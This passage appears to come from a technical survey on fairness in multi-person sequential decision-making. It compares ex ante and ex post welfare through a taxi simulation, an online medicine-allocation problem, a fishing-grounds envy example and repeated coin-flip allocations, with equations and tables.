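Peng and colleagues show that ESR is still manageable when there are few people. Their algorithm works backwards from the final totals, as any ESR controller with a record of past utilities can, but it rounds the totals to a grid to limit the number of cases. If small changes in the totals cause only small changes in welfare, a fine enough grid makes the error as small as the designer wants. An OWA meets this condition easily, because changing the totals by $\delta$ altogether changes it by at most $w_1\delta$. The running time grows in proportion to:

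$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^n$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ is the spacing of the grid and $n$ is the number of people. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, $(T/\alpha)^n$ is 10,000 for two people, 10 billion for five and $10^{20}$ for ten. This growth is consistent with the hardness result, which applies when the number of people is not fixed.

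Peng and colleagues tested the new algorithm on Fan and colleagues' taxi simulation. With five routes, it achieved a geometric mean of about 2.3, compared with 1.2 for the earlier algorithm and 0 for policies that switched between routes at fixed intervals. But with two routes and the minimum as the welfare function, one of the switching policies did better, scoring about 4.1 compared with 3.0 for the new algorithm. The tests used a coarser grid than the theoretical guarantee requires.

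### Allocating before everyone has arrived

ESR can also have drawbacks when the controller must act before it knows what later people will need. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a problem that could arise in the clinic. The controller has one unit of a divisible medicine for $n$ patients, who arrive one at a time. As each patient arrives, the controller learns how much that patient would gain per unit and immediately decides how much to give. For later patients, it knows only the probability distributions of their gains, which are independent of one another. The paper compares the controller with a clairvoyant who knows every patient's gain from the start.

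They use a family of welfare functions in which a parameter $\alpha$ sets the aversion to inequality:

$$W_\alpha(u) = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the average. It approaches the geometric mean as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the minimum as $\alpha$ grows without limit. The table lists the share of the clairvoyant's value that the best controller can guarantee, whatever the probabilities are.

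| Aversion to inequality | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (average) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| α between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| α = 1 (geometric mean) | 1/2 | 1 |
| α above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n |

To see why the ex ante share cannot be above a half, suppose Ann arrives first and gains 1 per unit, while Bob gains 100 per unit with probability 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. Bob's expected gain equals the share the controller saves for him, so the two expected utilities add up to at most 1 and the best equal result is 0.5 each. The clairvoyant gives Ann everything when the medicine would not help Bob and gives Bob almost everything when it would, so each of them expects about 0.99.

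The guarantee of a half comes from a classic result that, for any fixed weights on people, the controller can secure half of the clairvoyant's expected weighted total. Dütting and colleagues use this to prove that if the clairvoyant can achieve some list of expected utilities, the controller can give each person at least half of their expected utility on that list, or come arbitrarily close to half. Halving everyone's utility halves $W_\alpha$ at every $\alpha$, and halves an OWA too, so the guarantee holds for both.

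This argument fails ex post because the controller must serve everyone well in the same state. Take the minimum as the welfare function, and suppose Ann again gains 1 per unit and arrives first. Bob has a 90 per cent chance of gaining only 0.1 per unit, and otherwise gains so much per unit that he needs only a trace of medicine. If Bob is hard to treat, the clairvoyant does best by giving him ten elevenths of the medicine, which leaves both patients with about 0.09. If he is easy to treat, the clairvoyant can give Ann nearly all the medicine, and both patients can have nearly 1. The clairvoyant's expected minimum is therefore about 0.18. The controller must choose Ann's share before it meets Bob, so it cannot achieve an expected minimum above 0.1.

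The controller's share of the clairvoyant's value in this example falls to a half as the numbers become more extreme. With $n$ patients, any of them could be the last who is hard to treat. Dütting and colleagues choose the odds so that each of these cases contributes about equally to the clairvoyant's value. The clairvoyant can concentrate the medicine where it is needed in each case, while the controller has to spread it across all the cases. The controller's share falls to $1/n$, which it could have guaranteed by dividing the medicine equally without looking at the patients' gains. For ten patients, the guarantee is a tenth ex post and a half ex ante.

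Below $\alpha = 1$, a large gain to one patient can make up for a small gain to another, so the ex post controller keeps a constant share. At exactly 1, the problem is trivial because equal shares maximise the geometric mean of patients' gains, whatever each patient gains per unit. That mean is the geometric mean of their shares multiplied by the geometric mean of their gains per unit. Fan and colleagues' hardness result for the same welfare function does not apply, because this medicine is divisible.

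The ex ante guarantee requires the controller to know the probabilities of the possible gains. If it has only samples of past gains and $\alpha$ is above 1, no finite number of samples guarantees more than $1/n$, so the advantage over the ex post rule disappears. For example, one patient might always gain 1, while each of the others has a small chance of an enormous gain that never occurred in the samples. The first patient needs most of the medicine, but the controller cannot tell which patient that is. If $\alpha$ is at most 1, a moderate number of samples guarantees a constant share ex ante, but the share that Dütting and colleagues prove is below 0.2 per cent. Systems that learn from data are therefore unlikely to get the full benefit of the ex ante result.

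### The fishing grounds again

Rare, large gains also cause the disagreement between equal prospects and equal outcomes in Igarashi and Oh's fishing example, where Tina and Sam divide two known fishing grounds and an unexplored one. A division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's share. If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, their expected catches are equal and neither envies the other in advance. Afterwards, this division is envy-free only if the unexplored ground has salmon but no tuna, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If each gets a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina envies Sam in advance, but afterwards she envies him only if that ground has tuna, so the division is envy-free with a probability of 0.99.

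The ex ante and ex post versions of the OWA also rank the two divisions differently. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and tons of fish as utilities, the division with equal expectations is worth 10 ex ante and about 6 ex post. The other division is worth 8 under both versions, because Sam never catches less than Tina.

A developer who chooses ESR must also choose the scale of the welfare function carefully. Igarashi and Oh point out that when people's utilities are independent, the expected product equals the product of the expectations, so the gap between ex ante and ex post disappears. A controller that maximises the expected product would therefore choose the division with equal expectations, by 100 to 75, although Sam nearly always catches nothing. If it maximised the expected geometric mean, it would choose the other division, by about 5.7 to 1. The product and the geometric mean rank outcomes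 in the same order when there is no uncertainty. Chouaki and colleagues use the product, and Fan and colleagues use the geometric mean. Fleurbaey's theorem supports the geometric mean, which is an equally distributed equivalent.

Equal prospects and equal outcomes are easier to reconcile when no single prize dominates. Suppose each ground's catch follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events, with the same average for both species. Igarashi and Oh prove that a division that is envy-free in advance, if one exists, then has the highest possible probability of being envy-free afterwards. For a broader class of single-peaked distributions, which may differ between people, they guarantee a probability of only $e^{-n(n-1)}$ for $n$ people, or about 14 per cent for two people and 0.25 per cent for three.

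Once the controller knows the expected utilities, it can check a division for envy in advance using only addition. Even with two people, computing the exact probability that the division will turn out envy-free is at least as hard as a standard counting problem with no known efficient method. But the calculation is practical if the possible utilities are small whole numbers.

### What repetition changes

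A separate toss for each dose leaves Ann and Bob closer together than one toss for all of them, and their averages tend to get closer as the number of doses grows. Suppose the controller flips a coin every day for a new dose that both of them need. Let $d$ be the difference between their average utilities after $N$ flips. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the ex post OWA of these averages is:

$$V_{\text{ex post}} = 0.5 - 0.2\,E|d| \;\approx\; 0.5 - \frac{0.16}{\sqrt N}$$

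| Number of flips | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post OWA | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.425 | 0.451 | 0.484 | 0.495 |

The ex ante value stays at 0.5, so 100 flips remove more than nine tenths of the gap. Alternating between Ann and Bob removes all of it after any even number of days, so an ex post controller that can alternate gains nothing from flipping the coin.

How the designers define a run can matter more than whether they choose SER or ESR. If each day counts as a separate run, an ESR controller halves the dose every time, and Ann and Bob average 0.4. If 100 days count as one run, the same controller would rather flip a coin each day than halve the dose, because flipping scores 0.484 and halving scores 0.4. It would alternate between Ann and Bob if it could. Flipping overtakes halving after four days, but a controller that considers only the worse-off person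 needs 16 days.

Repetition does not help if the people change. If the controller flips once for each of 100 different pairs of patients, half the patients get a full cure and the other half get nothing. Repetition also does not help if the first loss is irreversible. If anyone who misses a dose dies, then after one flip either Ann or Bob is dead and the other gets every later dose. The value stays at 0.3 however long the clinic operates, and alternating would be no better.

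Discounting limits the effect too. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the value never rises above about 0.46, because the first few flips count most toward the total. Developers who train a system on discounted returns may therefore account for less repetition than its users will experience.

The flips must also be independent. Suppose every draw favours the same person by 60 to 40, and Ann and Bob are equally likely to be that person. Each still has an expected utility of 0.5, but their averages will settle about 0.2 apart, and the value will approach 0.46 rather than 0.5. In an extreme case, training can be equally likely to produce a policy that always favours Ann or one that always favours Bob. Their prospects are equal before training, and the system would look perfectly fair when averaged over many training runs. But the clinic will use only one of these policies, and its value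 is 0.3 however often it is used.
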